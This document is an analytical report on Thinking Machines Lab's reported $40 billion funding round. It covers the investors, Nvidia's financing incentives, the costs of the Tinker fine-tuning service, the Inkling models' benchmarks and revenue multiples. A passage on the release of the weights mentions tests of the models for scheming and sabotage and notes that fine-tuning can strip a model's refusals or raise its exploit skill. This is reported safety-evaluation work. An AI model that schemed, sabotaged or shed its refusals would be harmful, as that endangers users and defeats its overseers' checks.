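Press reports link only two investors to the new round, Accel and Nvidia, and both already own shares in Thinking Machines Lab. That makes the $40 billion valuation weaker evidence of what the company is worth, because a higher price also raises the paper value of the shares they already hold. But existing investors often see a company's accounts, so they may know better than outsiders what they are buying.

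| Investor | Earlier investment | Part in the new round |
|---|---|---|
| Accel | Seed round | Reported lead |
| Nvidia | Seed round and March 2026 | Reported in talks in September, unconfirmed since |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Led the seed round | Unknown |
| AMD, Cisco, ServiceNow, Jane Street | Seed round | Unknown |
| Conviction Partners, Lightspeed, GV | Seed round, though the company did not name them | Unknown |
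| Albanian state | Seed round, according to Sacra | Unknown |

Sunil is the source for GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

### Accel

Accel is a Californian venture capital firm that became famous for backing Facebook in 2005. In June 2025, Bloomberg Law's sources named it as a seed investor in Thinking Machines, three weeks before the company did. The size of its stake is not public.

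Accel led at least two other large AI rounds in autumn 2026. In October it led a $750 million round for Modal, a New York company that rents out computing power. The round valued Modal at $15.75 billion, up from $4.65 billion five months earlier, according to Stanciuc's *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn* (2026). In November Accel led a $277 million seed round for Marlowe, a six-month-old company that plans data centres without Nvidia chips. The round valued Marlowe at $1.15 billion, and the company will start with chips from AMD and the start-up Etched, according to *Accel Leads a $277 Million Seed Round for Marlowe* (2026).

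Accel shared both rounds with other firms, including at least seven in Modal's. If Nvidia supplies $2.5 billion of the $5 billion for Thinking Machines, other investors must provide the remaining $2.5 billion, more than three times the whole Modal round. Accel probably won't provide all of it, so more investors should become known as the closing approaches.

Accel has not publicly explained why it would back Thinking Machines at this price, but its other deals suggest a reason. All three companies serve businesses that want to run or adapt AI models themselves, so Accel may be betting on that market more than on any one company in it.

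Modal plans to launch more products for training and fine-tuning models, which would compete with Thinking Machines' Tinker. Venture firms often avoid backing direct competitors because they would learn the confidential plans of both. Thinking Machines could ask Accel to keep the partner who handles its investment away from Modal's affairs.

Accel's seed shares give it a reason to accept a high price, but probably a weak one. Suppose it invested $100 million in the seed round and now invests $1 billion, and that the fair price per share is 25% below the one it pays. The new price would overstate the value of its old shares by about $80 million, but Accel would overpay for the new ones by $250 million. The incentive would be stronger if Accel were leading the round with a small investment and Nvidia were providing most of the money, so it would be useful to know how much each is investing.

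### Andreessen Horowitz and the other seed investors

There is no report that Andreessen Horowitz will invest more money. An investor that owned 5% before this round would have to buy 5% of the new shares, for $250 million, to stay at 5%. If Andreessen Horowitz has the usual right to maintain its stake and doesn't use it, other investors would have reason to ask why. The reason could be routine, such as a limit on how much one of its funds may invest in a single company.

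AMD invested in Thinking Machines, a possible customer, in July 2025. Eight months later, Thinking Machines announced plans for a gigawatt of Nvidia's systems, which gives AMD less reason to invest again. The announcement did not make Nvidia the only supplier, so AMD may still hope to sell the company chips. There are no reports on whether Cisco, ServiceNow, Jane Street or the smaller seed investors are taking part in the new round.

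### What Nvidia has promised

In September, Nvidia was discussing investing half of the round, which would come to $2.5 billion to $3 billion, according to The Next Web. No known report from November confirms that share. DoNews named no investors, and none appear in the headline or summary of Стаценко's article. The latest evidence for Nvidia's participation is therefore two months older than the latest for Accel's.

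Nvidia's existing partnership with the company is much better documented. On 10 March 2026, Thinking Machines Lab announced that the two companies would deploy "at least one gigawatt" of Vera Rubin systems over several years, starting in early 2027. Vera Rubin is Nvidia's newest generation of AI hardware, and its main version, the NVL72, has 72 AI chips in one rack. Thinking Machines will use the systems to train its models and run its services for customers. The companies also agreed to work together to design training and serving systems for Nvidia's hardware and make open models more widely available.

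The announcement does not give the price or location of the systems, or the size of Nvidia's investment. It also does not specify who will own the hardware, or what happens if Thinking Machines cannot pay for all of it. Early 2027 is the target for the first deployment, so the full gigawatt could take years longer.

Nvidia announced in its results of 17 November 2026 that it had begun shipping the NVL72 hardware, but Thinking Machines still needs buildings, electricity and money.

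### What a gigawatt costs

A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If one rack and its share of the cooling use 250 kilowatts, a gigawatt is enough for 4,000 racks, or 288,000 AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest AI data centre in operation, xAI's Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. Thinking Machines plans to use about as much, although it could spread this over several sites.

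In August 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. On those figures, the whole $5 billion would pay for 8% to 10% of the planned gigawatt. The share may be smaller, because Huang spoke before Vera Rubin went on sale and has since indicated that each new generation brings Nvidia more revenue per gigawatt.

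Thinking Machines does not have to buy the systems, however. The company wants to use the new money to train models, hire staff and rent computing infrastructure, according to PYMNTS's summary of The Information's first report.

Typically, the AI company signs a multi-year contract with a cloud provider. The provider borrows money to buy the chips, often using the contract as security, and installs them in a data centre it owns or leases. The AI company pays rent once the systems are running. It avoids the $50 billion construction bill but usually has to pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it.

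In 2025, OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion over about five years to rent 4.5 gigawatts of computing capacity, or roughly $13 billion per gigawatt per year. The table uses that rate to estimate how long $5 billion would last if Thinking Machines spent it all on rent and had no other income.

| Capacity rented | Rent per year | $5 billion would last |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | $1.3 billion | 3 years 9 months |
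| 250 megawatts | $3.3 billion | 18 months |
| 500 megawatts | $6.7 billion | 9 months |
| 1 gigawatt | $13.3 billion | 4.5 months |

The new money could pay for a first stage of perhaps 100 to 250 megawatts. Building the full gigawatt would require far more revenue than the company has now, or more investment.

Renting is also difficult for a young company because lenders want confidence that the tenant can pay for years, and Thinking Machines has a short record and modest revenue. A provider could ask for a large deposit, or for a guarantee from a stronger company such as Nvidia. Nvidia has given similar help to the cloud company CoreWeave, which disclosed in September 2025 that Nvidia had agreed to buy, until 2032, the computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others. A guarantee for Thinking Machines could be worth more than the $2.5 billion investment, and the new investors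 should ask whether Nvidia has given one.

The provider for the Vera Rubin systems is not public. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists five cloud companies that already have them: CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. Google is a plausible candidate because Thinking Machines reportedly has a cloud contract with it, but the March announcement doesn't mention Google, and the contract may cover other hardware. If Google provides the capacity, it would be a second supplier with a financial interest in Thinking Machines, through GV.

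### Following one dollar from Nvidia and back

Suppose Nvidia pays $1 for new shares in Thinking Machines. Thinking Machines spends 20 cents on salaries and other costs and pays 80 cents in rent to a cloud provider. The provider uses 60 cents of the rent to cover the cost of building and equipping the data centre, and the other 20 cents cover electricity, staff, interest and profit. These proportions are invented, but Huang's figures imply that about 64% of that building and equipping cost goes to Nvidia. Nvidia would therefore get back about 38 cents of its dollar as revenue.

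Nvidia's gross margin, the part of its revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, so about 28 of the 38 cents would be gross profit. Nvidia would own $1 worth of shares at a net cost of 72 cents, before tax. On these assumptions, investing at a $40 billion valuation would cost Nvidia about as much as investing at $29 billion would cost Accel, which has no chips to sell.

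Nvidia gets this discount only if the investment leads to a sale it would not otherwise have made. If another customer would have bought the same chips at the same price, Nvidia would have earned the 28 cents anyway, and its shares in Thinking Machines would cost it the full dollar.

The order of payments also favours Nvidia. The cloud provider buys the chips, mostly with borrowed money, before Thinking Machines starts paying rent. A full gigawatt would bring Nvidia about $35 billion in sales, or 12 to 14 times the investment under discussion. If Thinking Machines then stopped paying, Nvidia would keep its chip revenue but lose the value of its shares. The provider and its lenders would have to find another tenant, unless Nvidia had guaranteed the rent.

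Nvidia has reasons for investing beyond these sales. According to The Next Web, Nvidia presents its investment as support for American developers of open-source AI. Anyone can run an open-weight model on hardware they own or rent, which will often be Nvidia's. Google, by contrast, can run its closed models on chips it designs. Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, according to secwatch.observer. If Thinking Machines designs its software around Nvidia's hardware, switching to AMD's later will be harder.

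Nvidia also depends heavily on future demand. Its commitments to pay suppliers for components and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October. If AI companies cut their orders, Nvidia would still owe that money. It can reduce that risk by investing a few billion dollars, a small sum by comparison, in customers that might otherwise run short of cash.

### Does circular financing inflate demand?

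Critics call such deals circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that buys its products. They say these investments make demand for AI chips look stronger than it is. The Next Web points to a second example from the same month, when Nvidia backed Nscale, a British data-centre company, before Nscale's planned stock market listing. It argues that stock market investors have treated such deals as growth when they should also see the risk.

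Accounting rules help explain the concern. Nvidia records the shares it buys in a customer as an asset, so the purchase does not reduce its profit. It records revenue and profit as soon as the customer's cloud provider buys chips. If the customer fails two years later, Nvidia has to write off the shares, but investors will already have seen the higher sales.

Something similar happened in the late 1990s, when telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to new telephone and internet companies, which used it to buy their equipment. Many of those customers went bankrupt after 2000, and the manufacturers lost both the loans and the orders. Nvidia mostly buys shares instead, which do not have to be repaid, so its investment doesn't add to a struggling customer's debts. But shareholders rank behind lenders in a bankruptcy, so Nvidia would probably recover less than a lender would.

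In November 2025 Huang defended the investments as a way to make sure that Nvidia's chips power all the leading AI models, according to Fortune (2025). That is a commercial reason for the deals, and it hardly addresses the charge. Nvidia responded more directly in a memo to analysts the same month, arguing that its investments were small compared with its revenue and that the companies it backed earned most of their money from customers other than Nvidia.

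The argument about size still holds for Thinking Machines alone. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, so $2.5 billion is about two days' revenue. Even the $35 billion from a full gigawatt would be only a third of one quarter's data-centre revenue.

It works less well for Nvidia's investments as a whole. Nvidia's balance sheet shows $43.4 billion of non-marketable securities, mostly stakes in private companies, on 26 April 2026, up from $22.3 billion three months earlier. The increase of $21.1 billion equals 22% of Nvidia's revenue in the following quarter, which is not obviously small. Some of the increase may come from rising valuations, because a company can mark up a private stake when similar shares sell for more. The total also includes the March investment in Thinking Machines.

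A new round at a $40 billion valuation could let Nvidia mark up its older shares in Thinking Machines in the same way and report the gain as profit. Having Accel as an independent lead investor would help Nvidia as well as Thinking Machines, because it would make that gain more credible.

The rise in what customers owe Nvidia is another possible sign that they are weak. They owed $63.1 billion on 26 July 2026, up from $40.7 billion three months earlier, according to the copy of Nvidia's balance sheet on opencapital.sh. The July figure equals about 60 days of sales. Customers may have been taking longer to pay, or Nvidia may have shipped more at the end of the quarter.

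The best evidence against the charge is that chips are still hard to get. Modal's chief executive, Erik Bernhardsson, wrote in October that they were "scarce", and use of Modal's service had tripled in five months, according to Stanciuc. Bernhardsson has an interest in calling chips scarce, since Modal's business is finding spare capacity. But if he is right, Nvidia could sell the systems meant for Thinking Machines to somebody else, and its investment changes who gets the chips more than how many Nvidia sells.

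Three kinds of information would help to settle the matter for Thinking Machines:

- Revenue from Tinker customers that do not themselves depend on Nvidia's money, compared with the company's computing bill. If they covered most of the bill, the demand would be real whoever had paid for the shares.
- The contracts between Nvidia and Thinking Machines. An investment paid in instalments as the company takes delivery of chips would look much more like a discount on the chips than one paid in full at the closing.
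- The price of renting Nvidia's chips. A steep fall would mean that they were no longer scarce, and that Nvidia might be paying to keep its sales up.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that demand for Nvidia's chips is mostly real, and a single investment in Thinking Machines would do little to inflate it. But Nvidia's willingness to pay this price is weak evidence of what the shares are worth, because it can profit from the deal even if they turn out to be worth less than it paid. Accel's investment is better evidence, as would be a large investment from a new investor with nothing to sell to Thinking Machines.

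### Whether Nvidia will still take part

Huang, who had announced the March partnership together with Murati, resigned from Nvidia on 12 November, a week after Business Insider's report. NPR reported that the board reinstated him on 23 November. Between his resignation and reinstatement, Nvidia's shares fell more than 11% in one day and were down 40% over a month, according to Tangermann's *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”* (2026).

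The Securities and Exchange Commission is investigating Nvidia's accounting. The investigation is at an early stage, according to The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026), and Tangermann found it unclear which accounting issues the regulator was examining. There is no established link to Nvidia's investments in its customers, but the company's lawyers and auditors will probably look harder at any new deal of that kind.

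Nvidia may also have chosen to be more cautious. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) mentions a plan to be more selective about financing AI companies. AiSeek summarises other outlets' reporting, apparently with software, so Nvidia would need to confirm this. Such a plan would threaten the round more than the fall in the share price, because Nvidia can easily afford the investment. The $2.5 billion is less than 4% of its $65.3 billion net profit in the quarter to October.

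If Nvidia withdrew, Accel would have to find another $2.5 billion or accept a round half the size. A $2.5 billion round would pay for less than ten weeks' rent on a full gigawatt, and other investors would wonder why the company's main supplier had stayed out. If Nvidia instead raised its share because others hesitated, the round could still reach $5 billion, but even less of the money would come from investors whose return depends on the shares alone.

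## What the company has built and sells

Renting a quarter of the planned gigawatt would cost Thinking Machines about $3.3 billion a year. Its main product to help cover that cost is Tinker, a service launched in October 2025 that lets customers fine-tune open-weight models on the company's servers. Since July 2026, customers have also been able to fine-tune the company's own Inkling models, which anyone can download for free. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) mentions a preview of "interaction models", a system for working with people, but Tinker's price list doesn't include it.

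### How Tinker works

Suppose an insurer wants a model that sorts claims letters the way its staff do. It chooses a base model from Tinker's list and collects several thousand old letters, each with the staff's decision. A programmer at the insurer then writes a short Python program on an ordinary computer. One line of the program names the base model, and the insurer can switch models by changing that line, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025).

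The program uses four basic commands listed by Sacra. "Forward_backward" sends a batch of letters to Tinker, whose servers run them through the model, compare its answers with the staff's decisions and calculate which changes would reduce the errors. "Optim_step" makes those changes. After repeating these two commands a few hundred times, the insurer uses "sample" to get the model's answers to new letters and "save_state" to store a copy of the result, called a checkpoint.

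The insurer decides what the model learns from and what counts as a good answer. Thinking Machines manages the chips, which is the harder part with a large model because dozens of chips may have to work together. Its software divides the work among them and restarts a job after an error.

Tinker keeps costs down with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of a model's parameters, whereas LoRA leaves them unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Most parameters are in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and training changes only A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the two together hold 131,000, less than 1% as many.

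Customers can download their checkpoints, but the extra parameters are useless without the base model. To use them outside Tinker, a customer must run that model or find another supplier that has it, which is possible because the weights are open. Customers may also have to move because Tinker drops older models. On 12 June 2026 it retired 19, including six of Meta's Llama models, according to Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*.

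### What a job costs

Tinker charges by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. It has separate prices for tokens that a model reads, writes and trains on, plus a fee for storing checkpoints. For Inkling 2 Small, the newest of the models large enough to need a data centre, a million tokens cost $0.30 to read, $1.00 to write and $1.50 to train on.

If the insurer has 20,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, it trains on 60 million tokens and pays $90. Testing the trained model on another thousand letters would cost less than a dollar.

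Reinforcement learning costs more. In this method the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Suppose a customer runs 100 rounds of 1,000 attempts each. In every attempt the model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 5,000, and it then trains on all 6,000. The customer pays $30 for reading, $500 for writing and $900 for training, or $1,430 in total.

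The table compares several models that Tinker offers on both jobs. It assumes that every model writes the same amount and excludes the discount for text that a model has recently read. Tinker offers the Chinese models only in versions that handle long documents, so the fairest comparison is with the long-document version of Inkling 2 Small.

| Base model | Developer's country | 60 million training tokens | Reinforcement learning job |
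|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small, standard | US | $90 | $1,430 |
| Inkling 2 Small, long documents | US | $180 | $2,330 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | China | $335 | $4,490 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | China | $299 | $4,850 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | China | $1,920 | $32,300 |

*前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西, describes a demonstration in which Inkling 2 Small on its own fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B. It prepared the data, compared training methods and corrected its own mistakes. The job took 4 hours and 17 minutes, cost $426 and reduced the smaller model's prediction error on new data by about 15%.

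Low prices help attract customers, but they also mean Tinker needs many customers. It would have to run about 70,000 jobs like the $1,430 one to bring in $100 million a year.

*Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) estimates that for small models that customers could run themselves, Tinker costs roughly two to four times as much as renting the chips directly. Huynh's employer, Beam, sells computing power and benefits from that comparison. But it is plausible that Tinker is the more expensive option for small models, because a small model fits on one chip and leaves Tinker with less difficult work to do. Huynh found Tinker cheap for large models and for occasional experiments.

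### The Inkling models

| Model | Announced in 2026 | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 July | 975 billion | 41 billion |
| Inkling-Small | 30 July | 276 billion | 12 billion |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 594 billion | 17 billion |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November | 26 billion | 3 billion |

All four are mixture-of-experts models. Much of such a model is divided into separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component selects a few of them to process each token. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters, and in Inkling 2 Small they make up about 3% of the total.

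The number of active parameters largely determines how much computing each token takes, and therefore how much it costs. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, because the next token may use different experts, so all of them must stay in memory. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, Inkling 2 Small takes up about 300 gigabytes, far more memory than an ordinary computer has.

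Thinking Machines trained the first Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. On release, the company called it "not the strongest overall model available today" and recommended it as a starting point for customers to build their own versions. Inkling scored 1257 in Design Arena, where people compare web applications without knowing which model built them. The Chinese model GLM 5.2 scored 1275, and the leader, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 1333.

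Inkling-Small nearly matched Inkling two weeks later at less than a third of the size. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), the team began training the smaller model later, after improving the data and the method. Inkling still had more factual knowledge.

Despite its name, Inkling 2 Small has more than twice as many parameters as Inkling-Small. It accepts text and images but no longer audio, according to PyTorchKR's *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저* (2026). It also splits text into tokens differently. In PyTorchKR's count, a Korean text produced about 31% more tokens than with Inkling-Small, so training on Korean text costs more even though the price per token is lower.

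Inkling 2 Mini is small enough to run on a laptop (merve, *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup*, 2026). It runs its middle layers three times for each token, so it can do more reasoning without more memory. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that it solved 48.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering test, more than any other open-weight model with under 100 billion parameters. Customers can run the model without paying anyone, so its commercial value lies mostly in attracting developers to Tinker.

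The company has been less open about how it makes its models. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found that the first model's documentation was much shorter than is usual for American AI companies, with "almost nothing of interest" about the training data. This fits poorly with the company's stated aim of making AI more widely understood.

### How good is Inkling 2 Small?

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines results from many tests into an Intelligence Index. Inkling 2 Small scored 31, up from Inkling-Small's 13, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Once Thinking Machines released the model's weights, it became the highest-scoring open-weights model from outside China. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a closed model, got the same score at its high setting.

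Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) reported that Inkling-Small scored 40 in July. Artificial Analysis has since made the index harder, so the model's later score of 13 doesn't mean that it got worse, and the 40 isn't comparable with 31.

The largest improvements were in agentic tasks, which a model carries out over many steps with little supervision. On AutomationBench-AA, the score rose from 5% to 46%. In a test of business projects that require spreadsheets, presentations and memos, Inkling 2 Small met 50% of the graders' criteria, compared with 20% for Inkling-Small. It also ranked above Claude Sonnet 5.5 at a medium setting on the same test.

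The model still has relatively little factual knowledge, answering 34% of questions correctly on one test, compared with 32% for Inkling-Small. But it declined to answer far more often, and the published scores imply that its wrong answers fell from about 41% of all questions to 18%. A business may well prefer a model that declines to answer over one that answers wrongly, but this model attempts only about half the questions, so it will need reference documents.

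Inkling 2 Small also uses about 150,000 tokens per task on average, roughly four times as many as its predecessor. Each token takes about 1.4 times as much computing because the model has more active parameters, so computing per task rises almost sixfold. The cost rose by nearly the same factor, from $0.20 to $1.18, but is still far below the $7.77 that Gemini 3.8 Flash costs for the same index score.

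Individual tests show how far the model is from the leaders. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published comparisons with its own models in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) and *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026). The table combines these with results from Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) and Artificial Analysis. For each test, it lists the best closed model and the best Chinese open-weight model with a score in these sources.

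| Test | Inkling 2 Small | Closed model | Chinese open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 25% | Claude Opus 5.5, 47% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 29% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) | 72% | GPT-6 Astra, 74% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 77% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 13% | GPT-6 Astra, 58% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 42% |
| PMPP-Hard (writing faster code for AI chips) | 54 of 69 | GPT-6 Astra, 63 of 69 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 60.5 of 69 |

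Small differences in the table mean little, because testers run the same model differently. For example, Thinking Machines reports a FrontierCode score of 28.5% for DeepSeek's model, while Cognition reports 19.3%. Differences in testing are unlikely to explain the gap on Terminal-Bench, where DeepSeek's model scored three times as high. Size doesn't explain it either, since DeepSeek's model has only 16 billion active parameters.

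Thinking Machines left the Terminal-Bench result and 16 others out of the table in its announcement. PyTorchKR found them in the model card, a separate technical document. Outside tests or the full card are therefore better guides for buyers than the table.

How well a model learns may matter more to Tinker's customers than how good it is to begin with. 智东西 reports that Thinking Machines tested this by training models to do investment analysis using companies' earnings calls. Inkling 2 Small was as good after 75 rounds of training as Inkling-Small was after 200, and it finished ahead. That is a useful sign, although Thinking Machines chose the task and compared the model with its own older one.

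### The release of the weights

Inkling 2 Small was a closed model at first. Customers could use and fine-tune it on Tinker, but they couldn't download their checkpoints until the company released the weights. It planned to do that the following week, after outside organisations had tested the model's safety.

The company appears to have released the weights as promised. They were not yet on Hugging Face on 7 November, according to PyTorchKR. By 13 November, the price tracker *Inkling 2 Small API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed the model as open-weight and showed five outside companies selling access to it, which they could not do without a copy of the weights.

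Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues for releasing a model in stages, because a company cannot take weights back once people have downloaded them and anyone can fine-tune a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Thinking Machines therefore plans to widen access as evidence comes in, and does not promise that every model will end up open.

The same document describes the tests of the two July models. Four organisations took part:

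- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tested knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

None of them found that the models would add meaningfully to the risks from open-weight models already available. Thinking Machines also trained versions to comply with harmful requests, and these were no more dangerous than existing models.

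Those results may not apply to Inkling 2 Small, which is much more capable. The company announced the model before the outside tests were complete, so the announcement includes no findings from them. The release suggests the company was satisfied, but an investor or a large customer should ask to see the testers' reports.

Testing only the original model may not be enough, because further training can make it more dangerous. Cognition trained Inkling-Small further and raised its score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting security flaws, from 11.3% to 34.8%. Cognition then withheld the new version's weights because attackers could misuse them. The weights would not have given attackers much new capability, since the Chinese model GLM 5.3 Flash scored 36.0%. But Thinking Machines' safety argument depends on other open models being at least as dangerous, and it will be harder to make if Inkling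 catches up with the best of them.

### How the company can earn from free models

Few customers have the hardware to run a model as large as Inkling 2 Small, so most will pay Thinking Machines or another company to run it for them. Of the five outside sellers in mid-November, Cloudflare, Modal, Nebius and Together charged the same basic prices as Tinker, while PrimeIntellect charged half. If those companies cover their costs, Inkling 2 Small is cheap to run and Tinker's low price is not just a subsidy from investors. But such low prices also leave little room for profit on running the model.

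Thinking Machines is not yet competing hard for that business. Its service for running finished models is still in a trial phase, and customers who want to use it in production have to join a waiting list.

Fine-tuning should be more profitable because fewer companies can offer it for very large models, though Modal plans to expand in that market. Open weights help sell fine-tuning because customers are more likely to spend months adapting a model if they know they can take the result elsewhere if Tinker raises its prices or closes.

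Thinking Machines also earns money from Tinker when customers choose other companies' models, including Chinese ones, but its prices favour its own. Training Qwen3.5-397B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, costs $6.60 per million tokens, more than four times as much as training Inkling 2 Small, although the two models have the same number of active parameters. Thinking Machines may run its own model more efficiently, or it may be accepting a lower margin to attract users to Inkling.

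The staged release also benefits Thinking Machines commercially, because Tinker was the only place to use Inkling 2 Small while the weights were closed. The company could withhold a stronger model's weights for months and give safety as the reason. It would earn more in that period, but customers who chose Inkling for its openness would have less reason to stay.

### Is there a market for an American open-weight model?

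Chinese open-weight models are also free to download, and several are better than Inkling 2 Small. Some American customers will still avoid them. A bank or defence contractor can keep its data in-house by running a Chinese model on its own servers, but it cannot easily check whether the developer trained a hidden weakness into it. It may also worry that the US government will restrict such models later.

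The best evidence of this demand comes from Cognition, which released SWE-2 Flash on 4 November. Cognition built the model on Inkling-Small and advertised it as "a fully American coding model". It wants companies and governments to be able to inspect the model, adapt it and run it in sensitive environments. Cognition's training raised Inkling-Small's score on FrontierCode from 3.2% to 24.0%, nearly matching Inkling 2 Small, which came out the next day.

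Thinking Machines may have earned nothing from Cognition's model, although it is the best-known product based on Inkling and good publicity. The licence lets anyone build on Inkling-Small without paying, and Cognition does not mention Tinker in its account. Cognition probably used other servers. It trained the model on a few trillion tokens, and three trillion would cost about $5 million at Tinker's list price. Tinker also uses LoRA, which is poorly suited to training on that scale.

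Cognition also uses a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for its strongest products, SWE-2 (September) and SWE-2.1 (November). SWE-2.1 scored 41.3% on FrontierCode, far above the American version. Cognition evidently thinks American origin justifies a separate, cheaper product, but not giving up Kimi.

That may change, because Cognition must have started work on SWE-2.1 before Inkling 2 Small was available. In Thinking Machines' own tests, Inkling 2 Small beat Kimi K3 on FrontierCode (25.4% to 17.3%) and DeepSWE (72.1% to 68.5%). But Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and may still improve more with training. If Cognition chooses an Inkling model for its next flagship, the case for Thinking Machines will be much stronger.

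The company also has American competitors. Inkling 2 Small beat Meta's Muse Spark Open on all five coding tests for which Thinking Machines published scores for both. But Nvidia, which is both an investor in Thinking Machines and a supplier to it, gives away its Nemotron models, and Tinker was offering the newer ones at half price in November. Doubleword's *Inkling* shows that one hosting company stopped offering the first Inkling on 30 October and recommended Nemotron 3 Ultra instead. Inkling-Small had already made the first Inkling look expensive, so the switch is weak evidence of demand for the newer Inkling models, but it does show how easily a host can replace one free American model with another.

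Customers with strict rules may also question how American the Inkling models are. The first Inkling uses a mixture-of-experts design from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and an early stage of its training used text generated by models including Kimi K2.5, according to weijinresearch's *Thinking Machine Lab’s Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI*. Most buyers probably won't mind, because the design is public and that stage used little computing. A government department that bans Chinese AI might, and that kind of customer is the most likely to pay extra for an American model.

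## Checking the price against revenue and similar companies

Thinking Machines Lab has not published its revenue. It had none in April 2025, according to Reuters' *A16z eyes leading mega round in former OpenAI CTO’s startup Thinking Machines* (2025). By September 2026, two news organisations had obtained revenue figures from people who knew the business, but one may be three times the other.

### The revenue estimates

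TechCrunch reported annualised revenue of more than $100 million, citing a source who, according to Sunil, had knowledge of the company's finances. The Information reported at least a few hundred million dollars, according to PYMNTS. Stephanie Palazzolo, one of the reporters on that story, put it in the hundreds of millions, according to The Next Web. RuntimeWire noted that The Information's figure came from people close to the business and was unaudited, and the same is true of TechCrunch's.

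The reports of $300 million and more than $100 million could both be right, but the sources probably looked at different months or counted different things. Somebody who had seen $300 million in the accounts would have had little reason to say more than $100 million. The higher figure may also have come from an interested party, since Andreessen Horowitz supplied details of the round for the same story. Nobody has said whether it supplied the revenue figure too.

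The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates that annualised revenue was between $125 million and $175 million in autumn 2026. FutureSearch started from the same press reports and gave more weight to TechCrunch's, so its estimate is not a third source. A cautious investor could assume $100 million, and a more trusting one $300 million. "Hundreds of millions" could also mean $500 million, though no source has given a figure that high.

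### What annualised revenue can hide

Tinker's customers pay for what they use, so their spending can jump from one month to the next. Suppose regular customers spent $10 million in August 2026 and one AI laboratory spent another $15 million on a single large training run. Annualised revenue would be $300 million with the laboratory and $120 million without it, so both press reports would be fair. One-off spending was likely that month because the first two Inkling models had just come out and customers were trying them.

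Revenue also doesn't account for costs. Sacra points out that the company has to pay for chips and technical staff out of what it charges. Tinker's margin is not public, but suppose chips cost it 70 cents of every dollar it earns. On revenue of $300 million it would keep $90 million, and a $40 billion valuation would be 444 times that. A software company with the same revenue that kept 80 cents of every dollar would have $240 million left, and the same valuation would be 167 times that.

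No accounting standard defines annualised revenue, and some start-ups include signed contracts that customers have not yet begun to pay for. An investor with access to the accounts can avoid these problems by asking for a year of monthly revenue for each customer, along with the cost of the chips that customer used.

### The revenue multiple

Investors often compare fast-growing companies by their revenue multiple, which is the valuation divided by annualised revenue.

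| Annualised revenue | Multiple at $40 billion (pre-money) | Multiple at $45 billion (post-money) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 400 | 450 |
| $300 million | 133 | 150 |
| $500 million | 80 | 90 |

The pre-money figure is the better measure of the business itself, because it excludes the $5 billion in cash that the round would add. The post-money figure is better for comparisons, since most companies announce their valuations that way. The choice between them matters much less than the uncertainty about revenue.

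The estimates were also three months old by early December. If revenue was $300 million in September and is tripling every year, it would have been about $395 million by then, and the pre-money valuation would be 101 times revenue.

### How fast revenue would have to grow

Suppose growth has slowed in a few years and investors will pay 15 times revenue for the company. That is roughly the multiple Accel paid for Modal in October, and it is generous for the stock market, where many software companies are worth less than ten times their revenue. At that multiple, a $45 billion company needs revenue of $3 billion a year, ten times $300 million. If revenue triples every year, reaching that level takes a little over two years (ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1).

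The new investors would then only break even. To triple their money, they would need the company to be worth $135 billion.

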